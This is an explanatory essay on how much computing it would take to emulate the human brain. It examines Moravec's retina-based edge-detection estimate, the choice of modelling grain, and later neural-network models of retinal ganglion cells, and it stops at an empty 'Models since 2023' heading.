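# How much computing would it take to emulate the human brain? Edge detection in the retina and the choice of grain

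## What does it mean to match a brain at a given grain?

People have been trying to work out how much computing it would take to do what a human brain does since at least the 1950s. John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, made an early attempt, published in 1958, the year after his death. Forecasters of artificial intelligence want the figure to help estimate when computers will be fast enough, and neuroscientists who hope to copy a brain in software want it to work out what machine they would need. Most published estimates fall between about 10^12 and 10^25 operations a second, and a few that include single molecules are far higher. The roboticist Hans Moravec reached one of the best known, 10^14, by comparing the retina with computer programs that find edges in pictures. Much of the spread comes from choices about detail, namely which parts of the brain a program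 has to represent and which it can replace with something that takes less computing.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly as many other cells. A neuron has a cell body, a tree of branches (dendrites) on which it receives signals, and a long fibre (the axon) along which it sends them. Pumps in the membrane of a resting neuron keep its inside about 70 thousandths of a volt lower than its outside. The membrane also holds ion channels, protein pores that open and close to let charged atoms through. If incoming signals raise the voltage by about 15 thousandths of a volt, a particular set of channels opens and the voltage briefly shoots up. Neuroscientists call this brief rise a spike, and say that a neuron "fires" when it produces one.

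The spike runs down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other cells. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a gap of about 20 nanometres and open channels in the next cell, slightly raising or lowering that cell's voltage. Modellers usually represent the expected size of this effect with one number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the history of activity on both sides of the junction, and much of learning seems to consist of such changes.

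A neuron typically has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the whole brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15. Firing rates are harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, and several early estimates of the brain's computing power used 100 as the average. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) prefers an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, mainly because of the brain's limited energy supply. By one calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the entire brain normally consumes.

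The standard account of signalling in the brain describes spikes and synapses, but cells also signal in other ways. Some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours through electrical junctions. Others release chemicals that drift through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells, and the non-neuronal cells called glia seem to do some signalling too. People who estimate the computing needed to emulate a brain disagree about whether a program has to include any of this.

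### The retina

The retina is a sheet of nerve tissue about half a millimetre thick at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, describes its wiring in terms of five kinds of neuron. Photoreceptors, which sense light, feed both bipolar cells, which carry the signal onward from a small area, and horizontal cells, which spread widely across the sheet. Amacrine cells interconnect the bipolar cells. Ganglion cells come last in the chain, and their axons form the optic nerve. These five kinds are broad families, and a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed thought that the retina probably has a hundred cell types. Some neurons this early in the sensory pathway don't spike, but release their chemicals continuously, in amounts that vary with their voltage.

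In the retina, about 10^8 cells feed the output fibres of about 10^6 ganglion cells, or about a hundred cells per ganglion cell on average. The retina discards much of the information it receives. In one estimate that Carlsmith cites, 36 gigabits a second arrive as light and 20 megabits a second leave through the optic nerve. The output mostly represents contrast, because a ganglion cell signals how the light in its patch of the image differs from place to place or from moment to moment. This is why Moravec could treat the million fibres as a million detectors of edges and motion.

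### Instructions, MIPS and FLOP/s

A processor works through a list of instructions, each a small step such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers or jumping to another place in the list. Moravec measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. Later writers mostly use FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic operation on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation.

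There is no fixed conversion rate between instructions per second and FLOP/s. An old machine might need several instructions for one floating-point operation, while a newer one can do several such operations in a single clock cycle. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom compared computers for which they had both measures. The two rose together, but the ratio between them varied by a factor of at least a hundred. Reading Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second as 10^14 FLOP/s could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

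FLOPs also vary in precision. The standard kind uses 32 bits per number, but measurements suggest that a synapse's strength carries only a few bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. Other authors count "synaptic operations", bits or "calculations". These differences are small compared with the spread of thirteen orders of magnitude in the estimates.

A count of operations leaves out memory. A computer also has to store the description of the brain and get each piece of it to the processor in time. Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument that memory and data movement are adequate, and warns that his figures therefore can't be used to determine which real machines would suffice. Moravec expected that computers with enough processing power would also have enough memory. Computers have tended to have about one megabyte for each MIPS, and if each of 10^14 synapses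 stores one byte, the brain has the same ratio, with 100 million megabytes and 100 million MIPS.

In the price records that Sandberg and Bostrom collected, the amount of working memory a dollar buys grew tenfold every 4.8 years, but memory access speed took nearly 19 years to improve tenfold. Machines therefore take longer and longer to read through all their memory once. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) name memory capacity and the links between processors, rather than raw speed, as the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating brains of mammalian size. In their mouse example, a brain model with fairly simple neurons needs about 10^14 FLOP/s, which one high-end graphics processor can deliver, but it also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and that processor has 288 gigabytes. Holding the model would take four to seven of these processors,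 which would then have to keep exchanging spikes.

### Grain

The grain of a program is the size of the smallest unit whose behaviour it must reproduce.

At the coarsest grain, the unit is the whole ability to recognise faces. The input is a picture, the output is a name, and any program that produces the name from the picture matches the brain at this grain.

The edge detector is a finer grain. The line where the friend's cheek meets dark hair falls across a small patch of retina, and the program must signal a step in brightness at that place, at about the right time. Any method of finding the step will do. For instance, the program could subtract the average brightness on one side from the average on the other, which would replace a hundred or more cells with a few lines of arithmetic.

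At the grain of the neuron, the program has to represent each of those cells and its connections, and make the ganglion cell fire when the real cell would. At the finer grain of the ion channel, it tracks channels opening and closing along the membrane. If the equations are right, they produce spikes without a separate rule for when a neuron fires.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from "computational module" at the top to quantum mechanics at the bottom. Their table of earlier estimates puts Moravec's at level 3, where a program represents populations of neurons by their average activity. Spiking neurons are level 4 and ion channels level 5. Smaller things also change faster, so a finer grain in space comes with shorter time steps. The roadmap uses 100 updates a second at level 3 and 10,000 at level 5. The computing required rises steeply at lower levels, but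 the programmer has to understand less, because the physics of molecules is well understood and what a given piece of cortex does mostly isn't.

Emulating the brain at a coarse level is justified only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap calls scale separation, meaning that its behavior at that level can be predicted without tracking the finer details. An engineer can predict what a computer will do from its logic alone, because the electric currents don't affect the logic as long as they stay within bounds. Turbulent fluid has no such separation, since the small eddies feed into the large ones and can't be left out. Nobody has shown that the brain has scale separation, or at what level. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that it does, and accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible otherwise. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced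 sensory decisions. This result counts against averaging over hundreds of cells, though perhaps less than it seems to, since an animal may be able to notice one artificially driven neuron without normally depending on single neurons.

Choosing too fine a grain can greatly inflate an estimate. Carlsmith illustrates this with an imaginary investigator who doesn't know how a V100, an Nvidia graphics processor, works. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. If the investigator counts one operation per transistor per tick, the estimate is 2 × 10^19 operations a second, about 200,000 times the chip's real capacity of about 10^14 FLOP/s. Someone who counts synapses may be making the same mistake. Too coarse a grain can make the estimate too low, because a program that leaves out something the brain relies on will fail at the task, however little computing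 it uses.

### Simulation and emulation

The 2008 roadmap distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. The brain can be described as a system with an internal state, a rule by which inputs change that state from one moment to the next, and a rule that turns the state into outputs. A second system *simulates* the brain if the same inputs produce the same outputs, within some tolerance, even if it works differently inside. It *emulates* the brain if its state also changes by the same rule, once the states have been relabelled to match. An exact match is too strict a requirement, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which makes any tiny error grow. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain.

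Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction between simulation and emulation, and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in that person's style. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. This makes the model a simulation, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

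In both documents, though, an emulation has to reproduce the causes only *at a chosen level* of description, which makes Moravec's programs hard to classify. Within each patch of retina, an edge-detection routine reproduces the result but not the cause, so it is a simulation of those cells. But a large program built from such routines, wired together as the patches are wired, would reproduce the causal interactions between patches, and someone who chose that level could call it an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues would probably disagree, because they concentrate on electrical activity at the resolution of single neurons. Moravec himself uses the word loosely, for programs that do a piece of nervous tissue's job, and requires only that they ["imitate the aggregate function of thousand-neuron assemblies"](#).

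The loose sense of "emulation" makes estimates easier to compare because it allows any grain, but it blurs a difference in purpose. Carlsmith considers only tasks, understood as relations between inputs and outputs, and sets aside whether the machine would be conscious or the same person as anyone. A program that needs little computing and passes every test of skill might be worthless to someone who wants to preserve a particular mind.

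### Enough, minimum and "equivalent"

"How much computing does the brain need?" can mean how much would be enough, what the minimum is, or how much the brain is "equivalent" to. Carlsmith separates these questions with an example. A town wants to build a brick bridge and has only one old bridge to learn from. If the old bridge is brick, the builders can count its bricks and learn that 100,000 are enough. But they can't tell from it what the minimum is, since a cleverer design might use half as many. If the old bridge is steel, asking how many bricks it is "equivalent" to has no answer until someone says what the comparison is for.

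Carlsmith finds four things that people might mean by the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s. The first is whatever suffices for the brain's tasks, by any method, but we can't determine the smallest such number, for the reason just given. The second requires the machine to work as the brain does, and someone then has to say how closely, because each level of detail in the roadmap gives a different number. The third counts only programs that engineers or a training process could realistically find, so the answer depends on how good the search is. The fourth is some analogy with the rated speed of a manufactured computer, which Carlsmith thinks either reduces to one of the other meanings or raises new questions.

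So a study of the brain can hope to estimate how much computing would be enough, *if somebody had the right software*. The minimum is harder to estimate, but may not be wholly out of reach. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith on the project, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, the amount of computing the brain does would help us estimate the minimum. Carlsmith did not look into this further.

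There are two main ways to estimate the figure. The *mechanistic method* counts neurons, synapses and spikes, assigns each event a number of operations, and adds them up. Carlsmith's version assumes that whatever happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only through the signals the cell sends out, so a model of the signalling is enough. The *functional method* takes a part of the brain whose work machines can already do, measures how much computing a program uses to do that work, and scales that up to the whole brain. The mechanistic method depends heavily on the choice of grain, as the example of the graphics processor shows. The functional method doesn't require guessing which biological details matter, but it needs a program that does the part's whole job, and a part that is representative of the rest of the brain.

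## How did Moravec get from edge detection to a figure for the brain?

Moravec's estimate is the best-known use of the functional method, and the arithmetic takes only a few lines. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec starts with the million fibres of the optic nerve, and counts one edge or motion detection for each. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to make one such detection. He takes the retina to get through about ten images a second, so a computer that does its job would have to run

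10^6 detections per image × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has roughly 100,000 times the volume of the retina, and 100,000 times 10^9 is 10^14.

The 10^9 is a count of steps in a computer program, not events in nerve cells. The hundred million cells that feed the fibres don't enter the calculation, so a retina with twice as many would get the same figure if its million fibres carried the same signals.

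### Why he chose the retina

Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue with a known function that some program already performed. The retina is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system, partly because it sits at the edge of the brain, where experimenters can study it in living animals. Its output is also easy to count. As Enroth-Cugell and Robson (1984) point out, the ganglion cells and their axons are the only link between the retina and the rest of the visual system, so the other retinal cells can affect what the animal sees only by changing the signals in those axons.

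Moravec had come to the question through robots. In the early 1970s he was working on stereo vision with a computer of about 1 MIPS, and found it far too slow to do even that in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that theory was what was missing. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he first tried to settle the matter by comparing switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits, which gave about 10^12 operations a second. In the mid-1980s, for his book *Mind Children* (1988), he replaced this with the comparison between the retina and vision programs. He got the same 10^9 for the retina as in 1998, but only 10^13 for the brain, because he used a smaller ratio of brain to retina.

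### Finding an edge

Many ganglion cells respond in one direction to light in the middle of their patch and in the opposite direction to light in the ring around it. Neuroscientists call this arrangement centre-surround. Its simplest version on a grid of pixels takes the brightness of one pixel and subtracts the average of its eight neighbours:

response = centre − (sum of the eight neighbours) / 8

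Suppose a cheek with brightness 80 meets hair with brightness 16, and the same pattern continues beyond the part of the grid shown in the table.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row above | 80 | 80 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Middle row | 80 | 80 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Row below | 80 | 80 | 80 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Response in middle row | 0 | 0 | +24 | −24 | 0 | 0 |

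In column 3, five of the neighbours are 80 and three are 16, so their average is 56 and the response is 80 − 56 = 24. In column 4, the average is 40 and the response is 16 − 40 = −24. Everywhere else the pixel equals its surroundings, so the response is zero. The edge lies where the response changes from positive to negative. Adding 10 to every pixel would not change the bottom row, so the operation works in both dim and bright light.

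A plain program for this has to fetch nine numbers from memory, add eight of them (seven additions), divide by eight and subtract. It then uses about two instructions to compare the result with a threshold, one to store the answer and three to move on to the next pixel. That makes 24 instructions, of which only nine are arithmetic.

### Detecting motion

A simple motion detector compares a pixel with its neighbour a moment earlier. For two pixels side by side, one version is

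motion = (left before × right now) − (right before × left now)

If a spot of brightness 9 on a black background jumps from the left pixel to the right one, the result is 9 × 9 − 0 × 0 = 81. If it jumps from right to left, the result is −81. A spot that stays on the left pixel gives 9 × 0 − 0 × 9 = 0. If the light gets brighter and both pixels go from 5 to 7, the result is 5 × 7 − 5 × 7 = 0. The calculation takes four fetches, two multiplications and a subtraction, plus the same six instructions of overhead, or 13 instructions in all.

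The detector only detects things that move one pixel sideways from one image to the next. In *Barlow-Levick Motion Selective Silicon Retina*, Delbruck describes a chip built on a similar idea, with the same limitation. It has 47 by 41 pixels, and inhibition from one side makes each pixel selective for direction. All the pixels respond best to the same horizontal direction and are tuned to one velocity. A program that checked for shifts of one to five pixels along both axes would need about seven more instructions for each of the ten shifts, bringing the total to about 80.

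### Is 100 instructions fair?

Moravec based his figure of 100 instructions per detection on his experience of what robot vision programs could do on computers of various speeds, and the 1998 paper doesn't break it down. Programs could follow a white line or a white spot at 1 MIPS, complicated grey patches at 10 MIPS, and roads at 100 MIPS. At 100 instructions per detection, 1 MIPS allows 10,000 detections a second, or 1,000 in each of ten images. Each image would then be about 32 by 32 points, which sounds about right for following a white line.

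The plain edge routine used only 24 instructions, but its surround of eight pixels is very small. On a patch of seven by seven pixels, the same method takes 49 fetches, 47 additions and about 104 instructions in total, which is almost exactly Moravec's number. A more faithful version would give each pixel its own weight, so that the influence of the surround fades smoothly with distance. On a patch of ten by ten pixels, this takes about 400 instructions to fetch 100 brightnesses and 100 weights, multiply each brightness by its weight, and add the results.

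A cleverer program can use fewer instructions. Neighbouring patches overlap, so the program can keep a running total for each column of seven pixels. When the patch moves one step to the right, the program adds the total for the column that enters and subtracts the total for the one that leaves. The unweighted seven-by-seven operation then takes about 20 instructions, and a larger patch takes no more. Moravec had this sort of program in mind. He says that at 1 MIPS the best results came from hand-crafted code that used the sensor data as efficiently as possible.

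So 100 is a reasonable middle value, with a range of perhaps 20 to 400 depending on how closely the program follows the cells and how well it is written. Moravec's own figures vary within this range, and so do his units. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) an assessment takes "over 100" calculations, and in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions, which puts the retina at "over 1,000 MIPS". An earlier text, kept online by the arts festival Ars Electronica, puts the retina at a billion "computations" a second, the speed of a Cray 2 supercomputer, and the brain at ten trillion "arithmetic operations". Fewer than half of the instructions in the plain edge routine were arithmetic, so the choice of unit can change the answer by a factor of two or three.

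Most of the remaining instructions fetch numbers and keep track of the place in the program, which a chip wired for this one operation could largely avoid. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) says that a general-purpose machine may need ten times the resources of a specialised one. The 1,000 MIPS is therefore the computing power an ordinary programmable computer would need to match a retina.

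The calculation also leaves out the work of condensing the retina's input. Moravec's program begins with an image of a million points, one for each fibre, whereas the retina begins with signals from roughly 10^8 light-sensitive cells. Fetching and adding 10^8 numbers ten times a second would take 2 × 10^9 instructions a second, twice his figure for the entire retina. A robot doesn't need this step if its camera has only a million pixels.

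### Ten images a second

Moravec gives no argument for ten images a second, and says only that the retina "seems" to process about that many. In bright light, people can see a lamp flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. To detect this flicker, a program must capture the lamp at least once while it is bright and once while it is dark in each cycle, so it needs at least 100 images a second. Others have used this higher rate, including a recent model of the retina, mentioned by Carlsmith, that works in steps of 10 milliseconds.

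The capacity of the optic nerve gives some support to the lower rate, ten images a second. In an estimate that Carlsmith cites, 20 megabits a second leave the eye through a million fibres. Each fibre then carries 20 bits a second on average, enough for ten values of two bits each. The tenth of a second that people take to recognise a picture is weaker evidence, because a delay of that length doesn't limit the eye to ten pictures a second. Even at an average of 20 bits a second, however, a fibre could carry its bits in a few precisely timed bursts, and a program that sampled only ten times a second would lose the timing. Ten may be enough for a robot that has to find its way down a corridor, but it looks too low for a program that has to reproduce what the fibres carry.

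The frame rate also affects the motion detector. At ten images a second, the 13-instruction version detects only things that move at ten pixels a second. Raising the rate to 100 images a second would let the same routine detect things moving at 100 pixels a second.

### One detection per fibre

Each fibre sends only one signal at a time, so one detection per fibre is a natural way to count. But the fibres don't all detect the same thing. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, a 1959 study, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found four types of fibre in frogs, each of which responds to a different pattern of light and dark in its patch. If several types cover the same patch, a million fibres cover far fewer than a million separate places. This doesn't change the total, because a quarter of a million places with four detections each still make a million detections.

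The estimate would change if a fibre's signal depended on several computations at once. A cell that fires only for a moving edge needs both of the routines above, so it counts as twice the computation. Moravec's calculation assumes that real ganglion cells don't do much more than this, which would have to be checked by experiments on retinas.

### How the result moves

The estimate is a product, so an error in any input changes the result by the same factor. The table keeps Moravec's factor of 100,000 for the size of the brain and varies the other inputs.

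| Inputs | Retina (instructions per second) | Brain (instructions per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec's, 1998 | 10^9 | 10^14 |
| 20 instructions per detection | 2 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^13 |
| 400 instructions per detection | 4 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^14 |
| 100 images per second | 10^10 | 10^15 |
| Two detections per fibre | 2 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 400 instructions, 100 images and two detections | 8 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^15 |

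The figure in the highest row is 400 times the figure in the lowest. More of the plausible changes raise the figure than lower it, and changing the frame rate has the largest effect of any single change.

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made almost the same calculation a year after *Mind Children*, in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He assumes that a centre-surround computation takes about 100 additions and that the retina repeats it 100 times a second, and credits both numbers to Tom Binford, a computer vision researcher. A million fibres then need 10^10 additions a second, ten times Moravec's figure. Merkle scales up by the number of neurons, which he thinks is 100 to 10,000 times as large in the brain as in the retina, and arrives at 10^12 to 10^14. He describes this as good agreement with Moravec. The agreement is partly due to his smaller multiplier,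 since Moravec's factor of 100,000 would have given him 10^15. The two estimates aren't independent, because Merkle cites Moravec's book and thanks him for answering questions.

Moravec also used chess to support his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a speed equal to about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported the estimate. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that efficiency beforehand. By the 1988 figure of 10^13, Deep Blue would have had about a third of the brain's computing power, and an efficiency of one third could have seemed plausible too.

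### What the figure assumes about neurons

Dividing 10^14 instructions a second among 100 billion neurons gives 1,000 instructions a second per neuron. Moravec says this is probably not enough to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He has in mind programs that each do the job of a thousand neurons. These would have to be very efficient, and each could use a million instructions a second, or 100,000 per update if it updated its output ten times a second, like the edge detectors.

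This is much more computing per neuron than Moravec allows for the retina, where 10^9 instructions a second replace 10^8 neurons, or ten instructions a second per neuron. An edge detector that replaces about a hundred cells runs 100 instructions ten times a second, or 1,000 a second. Yet *Ripples and Puddles* describes the grain of the estimate as a few hundred thousand calculations a second for a few hundred neurons. That matches Moravec's average for the brain, but per neuron it is a hundred times what his edge detectors use. The difference comes from the last step of the calculation, which scales up from the retina by volume. By his numbers, the brain has 100,000 times the retina's volume but only 1,000 times as many neurons.

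## How much computing does it take to reproduce the retina?

Moravec's 10^9 instructions a second would let a computer detect edges and motion, but the retina does more. Since he made his estimate, neuroscientists have trained artificial neural networks to predict how ganglion cells fire, and Carlsmith has worked out how much computing two of these networks would need for a whole human retina. He gets 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, which are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure.

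### What edge and motion detection leave out

Carlsmith takes several examples from *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed*, a 2010 review by Tim Gollisch and Markus Meister. One is motion anticipation. Photoreceptors take time to respond to light, so the wave of ganglion cell activity should lag behind a bar moving across the retina. In experiments the wave is shifted forward, which seems to make up for the delay. The usual explanation is that inhibition arrives slightly after excitation and cuts off the firing at the back of the wave, so the peak moves towards the front.

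Ganglion cells also respond when an expected event doesn't happen, which neither of Moravec's two routines would do. If a light flashes 6 to 12 times a second and then skips one flash, some cells fire a burst at about the time the missing flash was due, and the burst is larger than their response to the flashes. With slower flashes the burst comes proportionally later, so the retina must keep some trace of the rhythm.

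The retina also adjusts its sensitivity to the light level, because ambient light varies by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, while a spiking neuron's output covers only about two. Centre-surround subtraction alone can't compensate for this. It cancels a constant added to every pixel, but if every pixel becomes 100 times brighter, a response of 24 becomes 2,400. Vision is also suppressed while the eye jumps from one point to another and the image sweeps across the retina. *Suppression without inhibition* (Idrees, Baumann et al., 2022) traces this effect partly to processing in the retina itself.

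Different types of ganglion cell do different parts of this work. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky January 23 2020* (2020), the neuroscientist E. J. Chichilnisky says that humans have about 20 types and mice perhaps 40, and that some types may be simpler than others.

Adding all this to Moravec's program would increase the computing it needs, but probably not by a factor of 10,000. If every fibre needed ten routines of 100 instructions instead of one such routine, the retina would take 10^10 instructions a second, still a thousandth of the lower network figure. Gollisch and Meister expected that much of what the retina does was still undiscovered, so ten routines may be too few, but most of the gap must still have another cause.

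### A network for the salamander retina

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) studied retinas from larval tiger salamanders in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*. Carlsmith used an earlier version, a 2019 preprint. The researchers projected greyscale photographs onto each retina as a grid of 50 by 50 squares and recorded the ganglion cells' spikes with an electrode array. The picture drifted slightly from frame to frame, as the image on the retina does when an animal holds its gaze, and once a second it jumped to a different place or a different photograph.

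They then trained a convolutional network, a program that applies the same small set of filters at every position in an image, to predict each cell's firing rate in steps of 10 milliseconds. The first layer has eight filters. Each takes the brightness of a patch of 15 by 15 squares over the last 40 steps, multiplies each value by a learned weight, and adds up the results. The network sets negative sums to zero and passes the results to a second layer of eight filters, which combine them over a wider area. The last layer computes a separate weighted sum of all the second layer's outputs for each ganglion cell.

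In the 2019 version, the correlation between predicted and recorded firing was above 0.7. That is impressively close to the highest score anyone could expect, about 0.8, which is how well a cell's average responses matched between two sets of trials with the same film. But the experimenters repeated the film only five to ten times, and more repeats would have raised that ceiling. The results also come from only 26 cells, including just one ON cell, the kind that responds to light getting brighter. Maheswaranathan and colleagues recorded a few more ON cells but left them out because their responses weren't repeatable enough.

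The best evidence that the network had learned something general came from its responses to stimuli not used in training. It anticipated moving bars, responded to omitted flashes and changed its sensitivity with contrast. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on random flickering squares, it did not respond to omitted flashes. The network trained on photographs could not distinguish an object's motion from the motion of the whole scene, but new versions trained on films of swimming fish could. The network's memory also lasts only 400 milliseconds, which rules out slower kinds of adaptation.

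### A network for the primate retina

In *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, Batty, Merel and colleagues (2017) also used natural images, with recordings from parasol cells, one of the main families of ganglion cell in primates. Their network is recurrent, meaning it feeds its own activity from one time step into the next. Its internal state carries a summary of past images, so it doesn't need to process 40 of them at every step.

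According to Carlsmith, this network captures about 80% of the explainable variance, the part of a cell's response that repeats when the film repeats. We can't compare that figure directly with a correlation of 0.7, so we can't tell from these results which network is better. Primate cells are a safer guide to the human retina, although the review *What the salamander eye has been telling the vision scientist's brain* notes that researchers have often found a principle in salamanders first and later confirmed it in other animals.

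### Counting the operations

Most of the salamander network's arithmetic is in its first layer. The eight filters each have 15 × 15 × 40 = 9,000 weights, and the network applies them at 36 × 36 = 1,296 positions:

8 × 9,000 × 1,296 ≈ 9.3 × 10^7 multiplications per step.

Each multiplication comes with an addition, and there are 100 steps a second, so the first layer needs 1.9 × 10^10 FLOP/s. The second layer adds about 10^9, for a total of about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. This agrees with the figure that Stephen Baccus, who led the work on the network, gave Carlsmith.

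The first two layers do the same work however many ganglion cells the network predicts. Each extra cell needs only its own 5,408 weights in the last layer, which cost 1.1 × 10^6 FLOP/s. For N cells,

cost per cell ≈ (2 × 10^10) / N + 1.1 × 10^6 FLOP/s.

| Ganglion cells sharing the network | Whole network (FLOP/s) | Per cell (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^10 |
| 10 (a typical experiment has 5 to 15) | 2.0 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^9 |
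| 676 (one for each position in the second layer) | 2.04 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^7 |
| 2,500 (one for each square of the image) | 2.24 × 10^10 | 9 × 10^6 |

Carlsmith uses the bottom row, rounds it to 10^7 and multiplies by a million ganglion cells to get 10^13 FLOP/s. He says he has no clear idea how many cells should share a network, but the sizes of the patch and the retina suggest that 2,500 is about right. The squares were 50 micrometres wide, so the whole image covered 2.5 by 2.5 millimetres of retina. One estimate he cites puts the human retina's area at 2,500 square millimetres, so 400 such networks would cover it, with an average of 2,500 ganglion cells each. At 2.24 × 10^10 FLOP/s per network, the total would be about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

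The primate network is much smaller but runs more often. Its first layer has 50 units, each of which takes in 31 × 31 pixels and the 50 values from the previous step. The second layer also has 50 units, each with 100 inputs. Each step of 0.83 milliseconds therefore requires about 55,000 multiplications and as many additions, or roughly 10^5 FLOP. At 1,200 steps a second, the total is about 10^8 FLOP/s.

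Carlsmith attributes all of this computation to a single ganglion cell, because he isn't sure how the amount grows with more cells, and so gets 10^14 for the retina. This is probably too high, because Batty and colleagues designed the network to share features between neurons. If ten neighbouring cells could use the same calculations, the computation per cell would fall to about 10^7, the same as for the salamander network.

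### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

For each ganglion cell, Moravec's program uses 1,000 instructions a second and the salamander network uses about 9 × 10^6 FLOP/s, or 9,000 times as many operations. A factor of 10 comes from the time step, since the network runs 100 times a second and Moravec's program runs ten times. Another factor of 40 comes from the network going back over 40 past images at every step, while an edge detector needs only the current one. The remaining factor of about 22 is mostly because the network applies eight filters, each covering a larger patch than Moravec's routines do.

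Image resolution makes no difference here, because four hundred networks with 2,500 squares each would take in a million points, the same number as Moravec's program. The networks would need more computing for a sharper image. The human retina has about five million cones, the receptors that work in bright light. With one input for each cone, every filter in the first layer would need five times as many weights to cover the same area.

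The network needs thousands of times as much computing as the edge detectors, even though it doesn't represent every neuron. Its first two layers have about 16,000 units, while an average patch of human retina of the same size has about 250,000 cells. The main difference is that the network has to predict how strongly each cell will fire in each hundredth of a second, whereas Moravec's program only has to detect edges.

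Some of the network's arithmetic is also unnecessary. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained each large filter as a chain of small ones, mostly 3 by 3 squares, then merged the chain into a single filter. The merged filter gives the same output but requires about seven times as much arithmetic in the first layer. Keeping the chains would cut the total arithmetic by three quarters without changing the predictions, to about 2 × 10^6 FLOP/s per cell for 2,500 cells and about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole retina. Reusing results from one time step to the next might save more, since the screen changed only 30 times a second and the network often processes the same picture three times in a row.

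The researchers tried to keep the network simple in one respect, by using only eight filters per layer. That was the smallest number that gave nearly the best accuracy, so a network with far fewer filters would probably predict the cells' responses less well.

### Smaller models

*Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* (Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues, 2018) describes a model with only two stages of filtering and a few thousand parameters. It predicted spikes 53% better than the classical model, which has a single filter followed by a threshold. If such a model has 5,000 parameters and uses each once every 10 milliseconds, it needs 10^6 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^12 for the retina, even if the cells share no computation. However, the 53% improvement was for random flicker, which is easier to model than natural scenes.

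A model of a single effect can be smaller still. Maheswaranathan and colleagues reproduced the main features of the response to omitted flashes by adding the outputs of just three filters. When the whole screen flashes at once, a single number describes each image, so three filters that each cover 40 steps need 120 multiplications and 120 additions per step, or 24,000 FLOP/s. In *Divisive suppression explains high-precision firing and contrast adaptation in retinal ganglion cells*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2016) modelled one type of mouse cell by dividing its excitation by a delayed suppressive signal. This short calculation explained much of how the cell adapts to contrast.

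Adaptation to light level should also take little computing. Meister told Carlsmith that a model with three variables can capture it. If each variable takes ten operations to update, updating all three for five million cones 100 times a second takes 1.5 × 10^10 FLOP/s. That is only 0.15% of a total of 10^13 FLOP/s, but it is 15 times Moravec's figure for the entire retina.

In 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar instead assumed at least one multiplication for each synapse in the retina, 12 times a second. With about a billion synapses, this gives roughly 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that Sarpeshkar gives little justification for these assumptions, and they leave out anything a synapse does between updates.

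| Program or method | Per ganglion cell (operations per second) | Retina (operations per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec's edge and motion detectors | 10^3 | 10^9 |
| Sarpeshkar's count of synapses | 10^4 | 10^10 |
| Two-stage model with 5,000 parameters | 10^6 | 10^12 |
| Salamander network with chains of small filters | 2 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Salamander network with merged filters | 10^7 | 10^13 |
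| Primate network, used for one cell | 10^8 | 10^14 |

### Models since 2023

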